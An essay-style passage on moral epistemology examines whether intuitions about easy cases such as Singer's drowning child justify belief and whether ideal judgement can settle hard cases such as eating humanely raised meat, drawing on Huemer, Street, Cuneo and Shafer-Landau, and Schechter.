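# Moral intuitions in easy cases and ideal judgement in hard ones

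## Moral intuitions, easy cases and hard cases

Moral epistemology is the study of how people can know, or reasonably believe, that something is right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about the value of moral intuitions, which are roughly the judgements people have about a case before they apply any theory to it. Some treat these intuitions as the starting evidence of ethics, while others regard them as leftovers of religion, custom and self-interest. Philosophers also disagree about whether, when intuitions are weak or conflict, people could answer a moral question by working out what they would think if they knew everything relevant and reflected carefully.

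In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1997) asks his students to imagine passing a shallow pond on the way to a lecture and noticing a child who has fallen in and seems to be drowning. Wading in would be easy, but they would muddy their clothes and miss the class. Singer reports that the students unanimously agree that they have an obligation to save the child. In a later telling, he asks them about their shoes and about being late for work, and they brush the question aside.

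Few teachers would expect a class to agree on whether it is permissible to eat meat from animals that farmers treated well. In *Difficult Cases and the Epistemic Justification of Moral Belief*, Schechter lists eating certain kinds of meat among his examples of difficult moral questions, along with whether to send one's child to a public or a private school and how to respond to minor rudeness. His examples are deliberately ordinary, and they show that difficult moral questions arise in everyday life as well as in cases about runaway trolleys and ticking bombs.

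### Two sources of difficulty

The meat question is hard partly because we lack information about how good the animals' lives were. Schechter asks how unpleasant life is for "humanely raised" chickens, and someone who has seen only the label may have no idea. Better evidence about farms would help. Bedke gives a parallel example in *Intuitionism in Ethics*. Two people agree that pain is bad but disagree about boiling lobsters alive, only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. If they came to agree about the neurology, we could expect them to agree about the boiling.

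Suppose, then, that all the facts are known and favourable. In *Eating animals the nice way*, McMahan (2008) uses "benign carnivorism" to mean rearing animals for food in humane conditions and killing them painlessly. Its defenders point out that the animals would never have existed without it and that they had contented lives. People who accept it while rejecting factory farming generally think that animal suffering matters but that animal lives matter much less. McMahan describes two possible grounds for that view. The first is that an animal's physical suffering can be as bad as a person's, while its best moments fall well short of what most human lives can contain. The second is that most animals cannot think beyond the immediate future, so death frustrates no plans of theirs.

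But the animal also loses something when it is killed. *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* proposes that it is wrong to deprive an individual of a good it would otherwise have enjoyed, unless something else justifies doing so. The essay also observes that killing a dog seems worse than killing a lizard, apparently because the dog has more to lose. A lamb at slaughter may have years of contented grazing ahead of it. Two people could agree about every fact of the lamb's life and death and still disagree about whether to eat it, because they could disagree about how much that loss weighs against the life the lamb did have and the interests of the people who eat it.

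In this debate, a hard case is one that stays difficult after the non-moral facts are known, usually because relevant considerations conflict. Someone who knows all the facts about chickens may still be unsure how to weigh a good life against an early death. Schechter notes that it may also be unclear exactly what the relevant considerations are and how strong each one is. In the meat question, for example, people dispute whether the fact that an animal would not otherwise have existed counts in favour of killing it at all. Bedke's example of pure weighing is the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man into its path. Both sides can accept that the five lives count in favour of pushing and that the man's death counts against it, but they disagree about which counts for more.

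A hard case may or may not have an answer. Schechter compares hard moral questions to difficult problems in mathematics and explicitly denies that a hard case must be a dilemma in which every available act is wrong.

An easy case, by contrast, is one in which a competent person sees at once, and with confidence, what is right or wrong. Confidence alone cannot make a case easy because, as Bedke remarks, what is obvious to one person or group may not be obvious to another. Some people find it obvious that eating meat is always wrong, and others find it obvious that it is fine. But if competence only meant giving the expected answer about the pond, competent people would agree about the pond by definition. Competence therefore needs an independent test, such as whether the person understands the situation and has no stake in it.

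Easy cases attract attention partly because philosophers build arguments on them. Singer first told the pond story in 1972 to support the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies to much more than rescuing children from ponds. Bedke compares two cases. In one, saving the drowning child costs $5 for cleaning your shoes; in the other, a $5 donation saves a child on the far side of the world. Many people who are certain that it is wrong to let the first child drown are much less certain that declining to donate is wrong. The easy verdict is therefore a premise for a disputed conclusion, and whether it can justify that conclusion depends on what sort of support an intuition gives.

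### What a moral intuition is

Philosophers use the word "intuition" in two main senses. In one, an intuition is a seeming, a state in which a moral claim strikes a person as true. Bedke compares it with perception. A straight stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a moral claim can seem true to someone who doesn't believe it. Convinced consequentialists think the right act is always the one with the best outcome. It may still seem to them that a surgeon must not take the organs of a healthy, unwilling patient to save five others, even though they no longer believe it.

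In the other sense, an intuition is itself a belief or judgement, one that the person has not inferred from anything else. *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* uses the word this way and calls intuitions "spontaneous". Its example is the immediate judgement that torturing a cat would be wrong, made without consulting one's other beliefs. A spontaneous judgement need not be quick, since a complicated case may take long study, much as a viewer may have to examine a detailed painting before knowing whether they like it. Whether a belief is an intuition depends on how the person came to hold it. The belief that killing adult human beings is generally wrong is an intuition for someone who finds it immediately compelling, but not for someone who reaches it by generalising from many particular killings.

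"Moral intuition" can mean either that a moral claim seems true to someone or that they judge it to be true, without consciously inferring it from a moral principle. This definition doesn't imply that intuitions are infallible or that people have a special inner organ for perceiving values. Some older intuitionists held such views, and *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* attributes much of the bad reputation of appeals to intuition to them.

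Psychologists tend to use "intuition" more narrowly. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of an intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. A flash of disgust and condemnation fits this definition, but the slow, cool judgement of somebody who has studied a case for an hour does not, although it can be an intuition in the philosophers' sense. What people report can also differ from what they find intuitive. Participants in experiments usually state a judgement or a degree of approval, and as Bedke points out, consequentialists who have stopped believing an intuition will report what they believe instead.

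### Justified belief

A justified belief is one held on good grounds, whether or not it is true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*, a person who believes that the sky is blue because they read it in a horoscope has a true belief but no justification for it. A belief can also be justified but false, as when a jury convicts an innocent defendant on evidence that would have persuaded any careful person.

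A person can have good grounds for a belief without basing the belief on them. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, set out the standard terms for this distinction. A person has propositional justification for a claim when they have sufficient reasons to believe it, even if they never form the belief. If you know that Simon said he would be home and that he is reliable, you have propositional justification to believe that he is probably home, even if you never think about it. A belief is doxastically justified only if the person holds it because of those reasons. Someone who ignores excellent evidence and believes on a whim lacks doxastic justification.

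Even basing a belief on good reasons may not be enough to justify it. Silva and Oliveira discuss an example from the philosopher John Turri, in which two jurors both know that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was seen at the scene by several witnesses and left fingerprints on the weapon. One juror reasons directly that these facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely. The other starts from the same facts but relies on a reading of tea leaves to conclude that they make guilt likely. Both use good evidence, but only the first juror's belief is justified.

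The same can happen with the lamb. Two people may know everything about how it lived and died and both conclude that eating it is permissible. If one has thought about what the animal gained and lost while the other simply likes lamb, their beliefs are not equally justified, even though they have the same information. Schechter bases his account of hard cases on this point, arguing that a justified verdict in a hard case normally requires some grasp of the considerations behind it.

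### The two claims

Defenders of moral intuitions claim that an intuition about an easy case justifies the corresponding belief. If it seems plain to someone that they must save the child, they may believe so on that basis, without first working out a theory of what strangers owe one another. Most defenders have a modest kind of support in mind. Bedke describes it as defeasible, meaning that later evidence or argument can remove it, as knowledge of optics removes any reason to think the stick is bent.

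The claim about hard cases is that people can settle them by asking what they would judge under ideal conditions, such as full information, impartiality, calm and time for long reflection. Moving from a person's actual judgement to this imagined one is called idealisation, and it is familiar from discussions of well-being. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the two are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. What she would want if she knew this seems a better guide to her good than what she wants now. Extending the idea from well-being to right and wrong takes further argument. Applied to meat, it means asking whether someone would judge a meal of lamb permissible if they knew exactly what the lamb's life was like and what it lost by dying, had neither a taste for lamb nor a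 farm to protect, and had thought the matter through for as long as it takes.

One can accept either claim without the other. Someone might trust their verdict on the pond but doubt that anyone's imagined judgement could settle the meat question. Someone else might distrust all present intuitions and trust only improved ones. In practice, though, reflection on hard cases often starts from easy ones. *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* approaches abortion from a more confident belief, that killing an innocent person is immeasurably worse than killing a lizard. The next step is to ask what explains the difference and whether a human fetus has the properties that explain it. An ideal judge who reasoned this way would bring some intuitions about easy cases into the ideal conditions, along with any mistakes in them that the judge failed to notice.

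"Settle" can mean two things here. On the tracking view, ideal judgements are good evidence of moral truths that hold independently of them. On the constituting view, ideal judgements or attitudes make moral claims true. A photo-finish camera shows which runner won, whereas the votes in a song contest make one of the singers the winner. Sobel makes the same distinction about well-being, separating desires that merely track what is good for a person from desires that ground it. The best-known constituting views in ethics are ideal observer theories. *Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2013) defines these as theories on which the attitudes of hypothetical ideal observers determine whether moral judgements are true. Their proponents typically make the observers well informed or even omniscient, as well as impartial and consistent, to remove the flaws that spoil ordinary people's reactions.

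On the tracking view, an ideal judge's approval of the meal would be strong evidence that eating the lamb was permissible, but the judge could still be wrong. On the constituting view, the judge could not be wrong, provided the conditions really were ideal. If two ideal judges disagreed, a defender of the tracking view could say that at least one had missed the truth, but a defender of the constituting view would have to explain whose judgement counts or accept that the question has no single answer.

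Different kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. Whether a seeming can justify a belief at all is a philosophical question, but experiments can show whether people's verdicts on a case change when only its wording or its place in a sequence changes. Verdicts that change in this way would be poor grounds for belief. For hard cases, researchers can give people more information, time or training and see whether their judgements change or move closer together. Surveys, fieldwork and history can show which disagreements last among people who know the relevant facts. None of these methods lets researchers observe judgement under ideal conditions; at best, they show what happens when conditions are closer to ideal. Testing whether judgements are accurate is a separate problem, which Musschenga illustrates with an experiment on choosing apartments. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis gave one of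 four imaginary apartments mostly good features, so he knew in advance which choice was best. A similar test might work for doctors who agree that a donor heart should go to the neediest patient. But people do not agree on the criteria for a correct decision about, for example, genetically modifying animals to produce medicines, so experimenters cannot score their answers for accuracy.

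## Arguments for and against trusting intuitions about easy cases

Experimenters cannot check moral judgements against known correct answers, so anyone who trusts the intuition that they must save a child drowning in a pond needs some other ground for trusting it. Intuitionists, who hold that moral knowledge rests on intuition, have looked for that ground in how things seem, in what it takes to understand a moral claim, and in the content of moral concepts.

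### Trusting what seems true

The philosopher Michael Huemer offers the simplest defence. In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his 2005 book *Ethical Intuitionism*, he proposes that we may reasonably take things to be as they appear unless we have grounds for doubt. He calls this principle phenomenal conservatism. It covers sight, memory and what he calls intellectual appearances, such as the impression that nothing can be entirely red and entirely green at once.

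Some moral claims seem true before we have reasoned about them. Huemer's examples include the claims that enjoyment is better than suffering and that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime he did not commit. If phenomenal conservatism is correct, we have prima facie justification for believing these claims. This justification can be defeated by evidence against the claim or evidence that the impression is unreliable.

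On Huemer's account, this support comes in degrees, and the easiest cases get the most. Most people think it right to flip a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. When Huemer replaces the one person with a pile of sand that will stop the trolley safely, everyone says to flip the switch. The intuition is clearer in the sand case, so the belief that flipping the switch is right is better justified there. Huemer also gives more weight to intuitions that are widely shared and simple in content.

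Huemer adds that denying phenomenal conservatism is self-defeating. Critics reject the principle because certain premises seem true to them and seem to count against it. If seemings justify nothing, they have no justification for those premises.

The charge that critics defeat their own case by relying on appearances works against someone who thinks no appearance ever justifies a belief, but few critics of moral intuition think so. A critic can say that appearances justify belief only when they come from a source with a good record or can be cross-checked, and that moral appearances meet neither condition. This critic rejects phenomenal conservatism, which covers every appearance, but can still use appearances that meet one of these conditions to argue against it. The charge also confuses what prompts a belief with what justifies it. Even if every belief begins with something seeming true,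 that may not be enough to make the belief reasonable.

Huemer has a better, related argument. Suppose we may not rely on a source until we have positive reasons to trust it. Any reasons for trusting memory would have to come from memory itself or from perception or reasoning, and the same demand would apply to those. Critics of moral intuition must therefore accept scepticism about everything or explain why intuition has to meet a demand that memory does not. Huemer thinks the different treatment is arbitrary.

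Backes, Eklund and Michaelson (2023) point out in *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?* that intuition in general has a poor record, and they cite the state of physics and biology when people based them mainly on intuition. Someone who trusts moral intuition needs to explain why it does better. Huemer can answer that logic also depends on intuition and does very well. So the self-defeat charge fails against the critics who matter, and the dispute depends on whether there are specific reasons to suspect moral intuitions.

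### Understanding a claim and the limits of moral concepts

Robert Audi, another intuitionist, holds that understanding some claims can be enough to justify believing them (summarised in Huemer 2008, *Revisionary Intuitionism*). For example, once you understand the claim that 2 is less than 3, you may believe it without deriving it from anything else. Audi calls such claims self-evident. If some basic moral claims are self-evident, a person who understands them adequately may believe them without further argument. Adequate understanding justifies belief without compelling it, so it is no objection to Audi's view that some people understand a moral claim and still deny it.

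It is hard to tell when understanding a claim is really what justifies believing it. Huemer mentions an axiom of early set theory, which states that for any well-formed predicate there is a set of exactly the things it applies to. The axiom seems right to most people who consider it, but it is false, because the predicate "is not a member of itself" produces a contradiction. Before anyone noticed this, a competent mathematician could have thought the axiom self-evident. Someone who thinks a moral claim is self-evident could be making the same mistake, and the obvious way to check is to see whether the claim still seems true after scrutiny. In practice, then, Audi's approach depends heavily on the appearances that Huemer starts from.

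Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, make the bolder proposal that some moral claims are conceptual truths, which hold because of the nature of the concepts in them. Their examples include the claims that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation or to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when we can do so very easily and at very little expense. "Wrong" here means pro tanto wrong, so other considerations could outweigh it, and the claims apply to beings like us in a world like ours.

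Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give four signs that a claim is a conceptual truth, and they find all four in the fixed points. Such a claim is necessarily true if it is true. It helps fix the boundaries of a subject, so a set of rules without enough of the fixed points would not count as a morality. Denying it would bewilder people who have the relevant concepts. We can know it just by understanding those concepts and how they are related. Someone who denies the fixed points therefore has a conceptual deficiency, though it may only be a failure to acknowledge that a concept applies.

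Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, reply by comparing moral claims with a religious one. A Christian might regard "benevolence is rewarded by God" as part of the framework of Christianity, but the concepts in that sentence cannot make it true, because they cannot make God exist. They guarantee at most that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Likewise, moral concepts guarantee at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong. An error theorist, who thinks that nothing is right or wrong, can accept that conditional without confusion.

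Cuneo and Shafer-Landau might object that "unmarried men are bachelors" doesn't need the qualification "if anything is a bachelor". Evers and Streumer answer that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" express the same concept, whereas more has to be true of the world for an act to be wrong than for it to be slaughter. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau deny this, an anti-moralist could claim conceptual truths too, using a concept that guides behaviour as "wrong" guides ours but applies to *stopping* recreational slaughter. Nothing in the world would then give us a reason to prefer our concept to theirs.

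This objection seems to me decisive against using the fixed points alone to show that anything is wrong.

 

The error theorist can accept every conditional on the list. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, is sympathetic to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's nonnaturalism, the view that some moral truths are not natural facts, but is sceptical of how they develop it. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, gives the fixed points a more limited role. He uses them to help define which systems of principles count as moral, then reaches such a system through reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

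### The demand for independent confirmation

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that interests and emotions can bias moral intuitions. For example, people have a motive to deny that animals' interests matter, because accepting it may mean giving up favourite foods. Huemer develops the worry by comparing moral judgement with jury service. Courts do not let a defendant's relatives or enemies serve, and they would excuse a rape victim from a rape trial. Nobody knows that these jurors would judge badly, but the risk is high enough that relying on them would be foolish. By the same reasoning, we should not rely on our moral intuitions without independent corroboration when our interests or emotions are involved.

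A more general objection is that we can check an intuition only by using other intuitions. *Moral Knowledge* answers that the same is true of memory and introspection, and that we can still check intuitions in the ordinary sense of the word. We can ask whether other people share them and whether they fit our other intuitions, and many intuitions fail these tests. Someone who finds abortion intuitively wrong can compare it with Judith Jarvis Thomson's imagined case of a person who must spend nine months as life support for an ailing violinist.

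This reply does not defeat the jury comparison, since a court can exclude a biased juror without having to doubt all testimony. But the comparison also applies to fewer intuitions than a sceptic needs. A person who loves lamb has an obvious stake in whether eating it is permissible. In the pond case, the person's stake is in keeping their shoes dry and getting to a lecture, and the intuition that they should save the child goes against that stake. Emotion is harder to rule out, because most of us feel strongly about drowning children. Still, Tersman (2007) argues in *Fresh Air?* that emotional involvement need not make a moral judgement less reliable, since we may need some empathy to see whose interests are at stake.

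Corroboration by other people is weak evidence if everyone shares the same bias. In a 2020 paper, *Trusting Moral Intuitions*, John Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau nevertheless argue that moral intuitions are trustworthy because they come from a social practice in good working order. Such a practice is long established and second nature to its participants, who have ways of criticising its results and use it to achieve things. Its results are mostly consistent with one another and with those of other sound practices.

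Backes and colleagues doubt that the social conditions add anything. They imagine Albert, who invents a reliable way to identify strains of coronavirus and shares it only with his lab. His method would not become more trustworthy by becoming popular or habitual. Coherence does not guarantee truth either, because a moral monster could be perfectly consistent. They add that astrology also has admired exemplars. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have since defended the social conditions. But agreement supports an intuition only to the extent that people would have been unlikely to agree if it were false, and evolution and upbringing might have led them to agree anyway.

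### Evolutionary explanations

In his 2005 paper *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer drew on brain-imaging research by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Tersman reports that thinking about pushing a stranger off a footbridge engaged brain areas associated with emotion, while thinking about flipping the switch engaged areas associated with reasoning. To explain the difference, Singer argues that our ancestors lived in small groups where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, and they evolved quick emotional responses to it. He argues that killing by flipping a switch is too recent for us to have evolved a similar response. He concludes that a conflict with intuitions of this kind is not a reason to reject a theory such as utilitarianism.

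Tersman thinks the argument is weak if it depends on emotion distorting our judgement, as drink might distort the judgement of a witness who reports a UFO. He thinks it is stronger if Singer is giving a debunking explanation, which accounts for a belief without implying that the belief is true or even likely. Tersman's example comes from the trial over the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. A court convicted Christer Pettersson mainly because Palme's widow had picked him out of a line-up. The appeal court acquitted him after finding that she had received information beforehand that could have influenced her choice. She might have been right, but her choice was no longer good evidence. Similarly, if evolution would have made us recoil from pushing someone whether or not it is worse than flipping a switch, our recoiling is not evidence that it is.

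Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, replies that Singer needs intuitions too, such as that five deaths are worse than one. Singer considers this one more rational and less open to evolutionary explanation. Lenman disputes that, citing William FitzPatrick's suggestion that a simple, undiscriminating concern for others might have evolved if our ancestors seldom met outsiders, because it would have wasted little effort. Lenman also cites Selim Berker's observation that we can dismiss a reaction to "up close and personal" harm only if we already judge that closeness is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral intuition. So Singer's argument is at most a reason to prefer some intuitions to others.

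Sharon Street's argument is harder to limit. She argues against moral realism, the view that moral truths hold independently of our attitudes. Huemer explains why evolution threatens moral beliefs more than perceptual ones. An animal that wants to avoid predators does better if it is right about where they are. Values, by contrast, influence which goals an animal pursues, and natural selection favours goals that promote reproduction, whether or not they are objectively good. If there are independent moral truths, selection would have led us to them only by coincidence.

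Cuneo and Shafer-Landau set out the evolutionary argument in steps. The first is that moral concepts place no limits on what a correct morality could contain, so there are indefinitely many candidates. The second is that evolution has pushed us towards a small group of them. The third is that if realism is true, only one candidate is correct, and the odds that we were pushed towards it are extremely low. They reject the first step. If a system that lacked the fixed points would not be a morality, there are far fewer candidates than the argument assumes.

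Part of this reply needs only the conditional that Evers and Streumer allow, that recreational slaughter must be wrong if anything is. In her argument, Street supposes that there are moral truths and asks how we could know them. If some things are wrong, then, given the conditional, we know at least one of them, and not by luck. But this helps only with claims on the list of fixed points. The fixed point about aid states only that there is *some* moral reason to give help that is very easy to give. That is much weaker than the students' verdict that they must save the child, and weaker still than Singer's principle about preventing bad things.

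### Confidence and upbringing

People often feel certain of what their society taught them. Huemer gives polygamy, infanticide and slavery as examples of practices that almost everyone in the modern West considers clearly wrong but that many other cultures accepted. He cites an ethnographic count of 1,045 societies with at least occasional polygamy and 186 that were exclusively monogamous. He acknowledges that a society's practices are only indirect evidence of its members' intuitions. Still, many people who are certain that polygamy is wrong would probably have been just as certain that it was fine if they had grown up elsewhere.

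Learning where a reaction came from can be a reason to drop it. Lenman imagines being hypnotised by psychologists to feel disgust at the word "often", feeling uneasy about a man who often gives to charity, and then discovering the cause. Any sensible person would then revise their judgement of the man. But people also learn arithmetic from their parents and teachers, and that is no reason to doubt it. Upbringing undermines a belief if it would have produced the same confidence whether or not the belief was true, and the best sign of this is that other upbringings produce equal confidence in the opposite belief. The objection from upbringing is therefore serious for intuitions about polygamy, but much weaker for intuitions about torturing people because they are inconvenient.

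Cuneo and Shafer-Landau report that people across times and cultures almost universally endorse the fixed points. But they also hold that fully competent people could not disagree about them, because rejecting a fixed point is itself a conceptual deficiency. This makes agreement among competent people true by definition, so it is not evidence of anything. They suggest that bias, factual ignorance or limited imagination often lies behind the rejection, and an outsider could look for those. But if a nihilist has considered the arguments and found them convincing, the only deficiency they can point to is that the arguments convinced him.

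Mogensen (2016), in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, argues that two people whose basic intuitions conflict should suspend judgement. His reason is that we trust our own intuitions without positive evidence that they are reliable, so we must extend the same trust to other people's. This is awkward for phenomenal conservatism. *Moral Knowledge* grants that if eating meat intuitively seems wrong to Thelma and not wrong to Louise, each has prima facie justification for her belief. But once they learn that they disagree, it is hard to see why either should keep all of that justification. Mogensen's argument does not apply to intuitions that nearly everyone shares.

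### Discounting the suspect intuitions

Huemer accepts much of what the critics say about bias and uses it to decide which intuitions to keep, an approach he calls revisionary intuitionism. It relies on a distinction between rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which are evidence that our grounds for the claim are unreliable. If I learn that my aversion to incest comes from cultural or biological programming, I lose a reason to think incest is wrong without gaining a reason to think it is permissible. We can therefore use facts about psychology and history to undercut an intuition without appealing to other moral intuitions.

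Huemer recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together instead of relying heavily on any one. He would discount intuitions that are peculiar to one culture or not widely shared, and distrust those that favour oneself or recommend behaviour that would have promoted reproduction. Applied strictly, these rules have large effects. Huemer thinks we should probably abandon nearly all of conventional sexual morality except general requirements of benevolence and respect. He also approves of Singer's discounting of the common intuition against infanticide, on the grounds that evolution, the appearance of babies and our particular culture could all have produced it. Discounting that intuition removes only one piece of evidence, and someone who thinks infanticide is wrong can still argue for that view in other ways, so the example is a weaker reason to distrust the rules than many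 readers will think.

The intuition that we must save the child in Singer's pond does fairly well by these standards, because accepting it requires some sacrifice and it does not make any particular society look good. The intuition that we may decline to donate to distant children does worse, since it is convenient for nearly everyone who has money to give. Huemer's rules therefore favour Singer's side, but they do not settle the matter, because the conclusion that we must give away almost everything is also hard to believe. A sceptic can use this conflict as a reason to suspend judgement about all of it.

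Street also objects that reflection cannot help if our starting judgements are contaminated, because we can only assess some of them using others. Huemer replies with an example in which six people witness a robbery. Two independently report the same number plate, and the other four each report a different one. The plate that two witnesses reported is probably correct, even though most of the witnesses are wrong. Six witnesses form fifteen pairs, and there are about 2.2 billion possible plates of six letters and digits, so the chance that some pair would agree by random guessing is about one in 145 million. Similarly, a coherent group of intuitions might be accurate even if most intuitions were not.

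The calculation depends on the witnesses not having conferred. People who share an evolutionary history and an upbringing are more like witnesses who have. Huemer himself stresses that each source of bias pushes in a particular direction, so biased intuitions may also fit together. For example, favouring one's children, one's country and one's species makes a fairly coherent outlook. Coherence is therefore good evidence only after we have removed the intuitions that a common bias could explain, which requires identifying the biases correctly.

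Huemer thinks some abstract intuitions are safer than intuitions about cases, because they provoke less emotion and neither culture nor evolution is likely to have shaped them directly. But people judge abstract claims by the typical examples that come to mind, so they can overlook cases that don't fit. For example, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause sounds right until people consider Huemer's case of two assassins, Lefty and Righty, who fire at the same man. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but Righty's would have killed him anyway.

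He puts most trust in formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without evaluating anything themselves. One example is that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Another is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. Suppose that one act lowers Ann's well-being by one unit and raises Bob's by two, while another lowers Bob's by one and raises Ann's by two. Many people think that certain ways of harming one person are wrong even when they benefit someone else slightly more. If a ban on such harms covers both acts, each is wrong, so the second principle implies that doing both is wrong. Yet doing both leaves Ann and Bob each one unit better off. Either the principle is false, or it is wrong to do something that benefits both of them, or the ban has to be drawn so that it does not cover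 both acts.

Huemer leaves the choice open, though he suspects that such conflicts may favour consequentialism. This suggestion shows a drawback of his method, since most people are surer that a driver must not run over one child to get two patients to hospital in time than they are of any principle about combining acts. In 2005 Huemer resolved conflicts in favour of whatever seemed most obvious, but in 2008 he warned against judging intuitions solely by how strong they feel. As he says, formal intuitions alone cannot generate any substantive ethics, so even a thorough revisionist has to keep some intuitions about what is good, bad, right or wrong.

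### What else could critics start from?

Lenman makes this last point against critics in general. The philosopher R. M. Hare hoped to derive morality from logic and the facts, and dismissed appeals to intuition as argument from received opinion. Lenman does not believe morality can be derived this way, and if it cannot, he does not see how we can argue about ethics at all without trusting some received opinion. He gives the example of the jurist Richard Posner, who attacks academic moral philosophy as futile but, when he discusses Thomson's violinist, objects that the foetus is no stranger to its mother and that abortion is an active killing. These are moral considerations, and they have force only for someone who finds them intuitively relevant.

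Lenman defends what Rawls calls considered judgements, which remain stable under critical scrutiny, rather than raw gut reactions. When rewording a question changes someone's answer, as in framing effects, he takes this as a sign that the person has more thinking to do.

Lenman's argument is effective against Singer, who wants to keep doing ethics. It has less force against someone willing to give ethics up, since intuitions could be our only guide and still be unreliable. This is less of a problem for Lenman because he is an expressivist. He regards moral intuitions as a kind of desire, so on his view there is no independent moral truth for them to miss. Realists believe there is such a truth, so they can't give the same reply.

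Huemer's *Moral Knowledge* considers a nihilist who argues that good and bad would have to be intrinsically motivating, that nothing can be, and that nothing is therefore good or bad. We can also argue in the opposite direction. Enjoyment is better than excruciating pain, so some things are good or bad, and one of the nihilist's premises must be false. Both arguments are valid, and Huemer recommends accepting the one with the more plausible premises. Hardly anyone is more certain of a theory of motivation than they are that agony is bad. This reply assumes that obviousness counts as evidence in ethics, which a determined nihilist will deny. But the nihilist's premises are also intuitions, about an abstract matter, and the debunking arguments give us no reason to trust them more.

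### How much justification survives

Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, compares moral intuition with a deliberately low standard, a coin toss. In his example, Jeb decides whether an act is right by considering the facts and consulting his intuition, while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren argues that neither the origins of our intuitions nor our disagreements show that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's. He notes that even a slight advantage could matter in practice. If a coin lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time, we should bet on heads, although we would not be justified in believing that the next toss will be heads. Likewise, an intuition could be good enough to act on when we have nothing better, but not good enough to justify belief.

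Intuitions about easy cases should do better than that, and Backes and colleagues suggest a reason, although they are critics. Colour vision gives more consistent results in the conditions for which it evolved than outside them, and they think moral thought may be similar. It plausibly developed when actions had direct, visible and fairly immediate effects on others, unlike many of the effects of taking a flight or buying a hamburger. If so, our intuitions should work best in direct cases, such as a child drowning in front of us, whereas Singer treats an intuition's ancient origin as a reason to distrust it. However, the comparison supports the consistency of these intuitions more than their truth, because it is much easier to find out whether a moral capacity gives consistent answers than whether it gives correct ones.

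The best-supported beliefs are that gratuitous cruelty is wrong and that another person's desperate need is a reason to help when helping requires almost no sacrifice. These beliefs are clear and widely shared, they do not favour the person who holds them, and the argument from concepts gives them some additional support. The belief that we must save the child is nearly as secure. For a realist, all of this depends on finding a full answer to Street. The intuition that pushing a man is morally different from flipping a switch has weaker support, because a debunking explanation of it has not been ruled out and there is no agreed account of why the difference matters. Intuitive disapproval of other people's consensual sexual practices has very little support.

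The case of the child drowning in a pond supports Singer's general principle only if that principle is the best explanation of why we must save the child, and a narrower principle about emergencies in front of us would explain this duty equally well. To choose between the two principles, we would have to decide whether distance matters and whether it matters that there are always more children to save. A person can be fully justified in wading into the pond without having settled either question.

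## Why an intuition about a hard case carries less weight

Even if intuition alone can justify wading into the pond, Schechter argues that it isn't enough to justify a belief about a hard case. Someone may know all the facts about two schools, and one choice may simply seem right to them. If they have no grasp of what counts for or against that choice, he thinks their belief is unjustified, however true it seems.

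### From the facts to a verdict

Schechter starts by setting aside factual ignorance. Suppose some parents are choosing between a public and a private school. They know how the schools differ educationally and socially, how their choice would affect public finances, and every other relevant non-moral fact. The case is still hard because there are considerations on both sides.

Suppose one parent moves straight from this information to the conclusion that choosing the private school would be wrong, without picking out the morally relevant facts, weighing them or working out how they bear on the choice. Schechter thinks this is plainly bad reasoning. Another parent might notice that the private school would help their child a good deal but that the local school suffers when families like theirs leave, and judge that the harm to the local school matters more. This parent could be mistaken, but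 has reasons for the belief.

Schechter then claims that to have a justified belief about a hard case, a person needs some appreciation of the relevant considerations and how they bear on the case. This appreciation can be tacit, so the parents need not be able to list their reasons. They can also miss a minor consideration, or even a strong one if the others would settle the matter anyway, but noticing only a few marginal points is not enough. Schechter admits that this standard is only a sketch. It will be hard to apply where people disagree about which considerations are central, as they do about eating meat.

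Schechter gives two reasons why the principle is not a version of Hume's point that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". First, in some easy cases we may infer directly that an act is pro tanto wrong from the fact that it will obviously cause great suffering and the alternatives will not, even though the logical gap between "is" and "ought" is the same as in hard cases. Second, even if the parents had a list of all the relevant general moral truths, they could not leap to a verdict, because they would still have to work out how those truths apply to their choice.

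A person can have a justified belief about a hard case without appreciating the considerations, through either testimony or a track record. A parent might rely on a friend with good judgement, and someone whose gut reactions have proved right across a range of cases has inductive grounds for trusting the next one. Schechter calls these bases "non-canonical" and limits his principle to beliefs based on information about the case itself. He also allows that a parent can be justified despite a reasonable mistake, when they have good but misleading grounds for thinking that some consideration matters.

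Schechter thinks many easy cases require appreciation too. He restricts the principle to hard cases because they illustrate it best and because he does not know where to draw the line. Extending the principle to the pond case would make little practical difference. The child will die without help and helping requires very little sacrifice, so anyone who understands the situation already appreciates what matters most.

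### Theorems and durians

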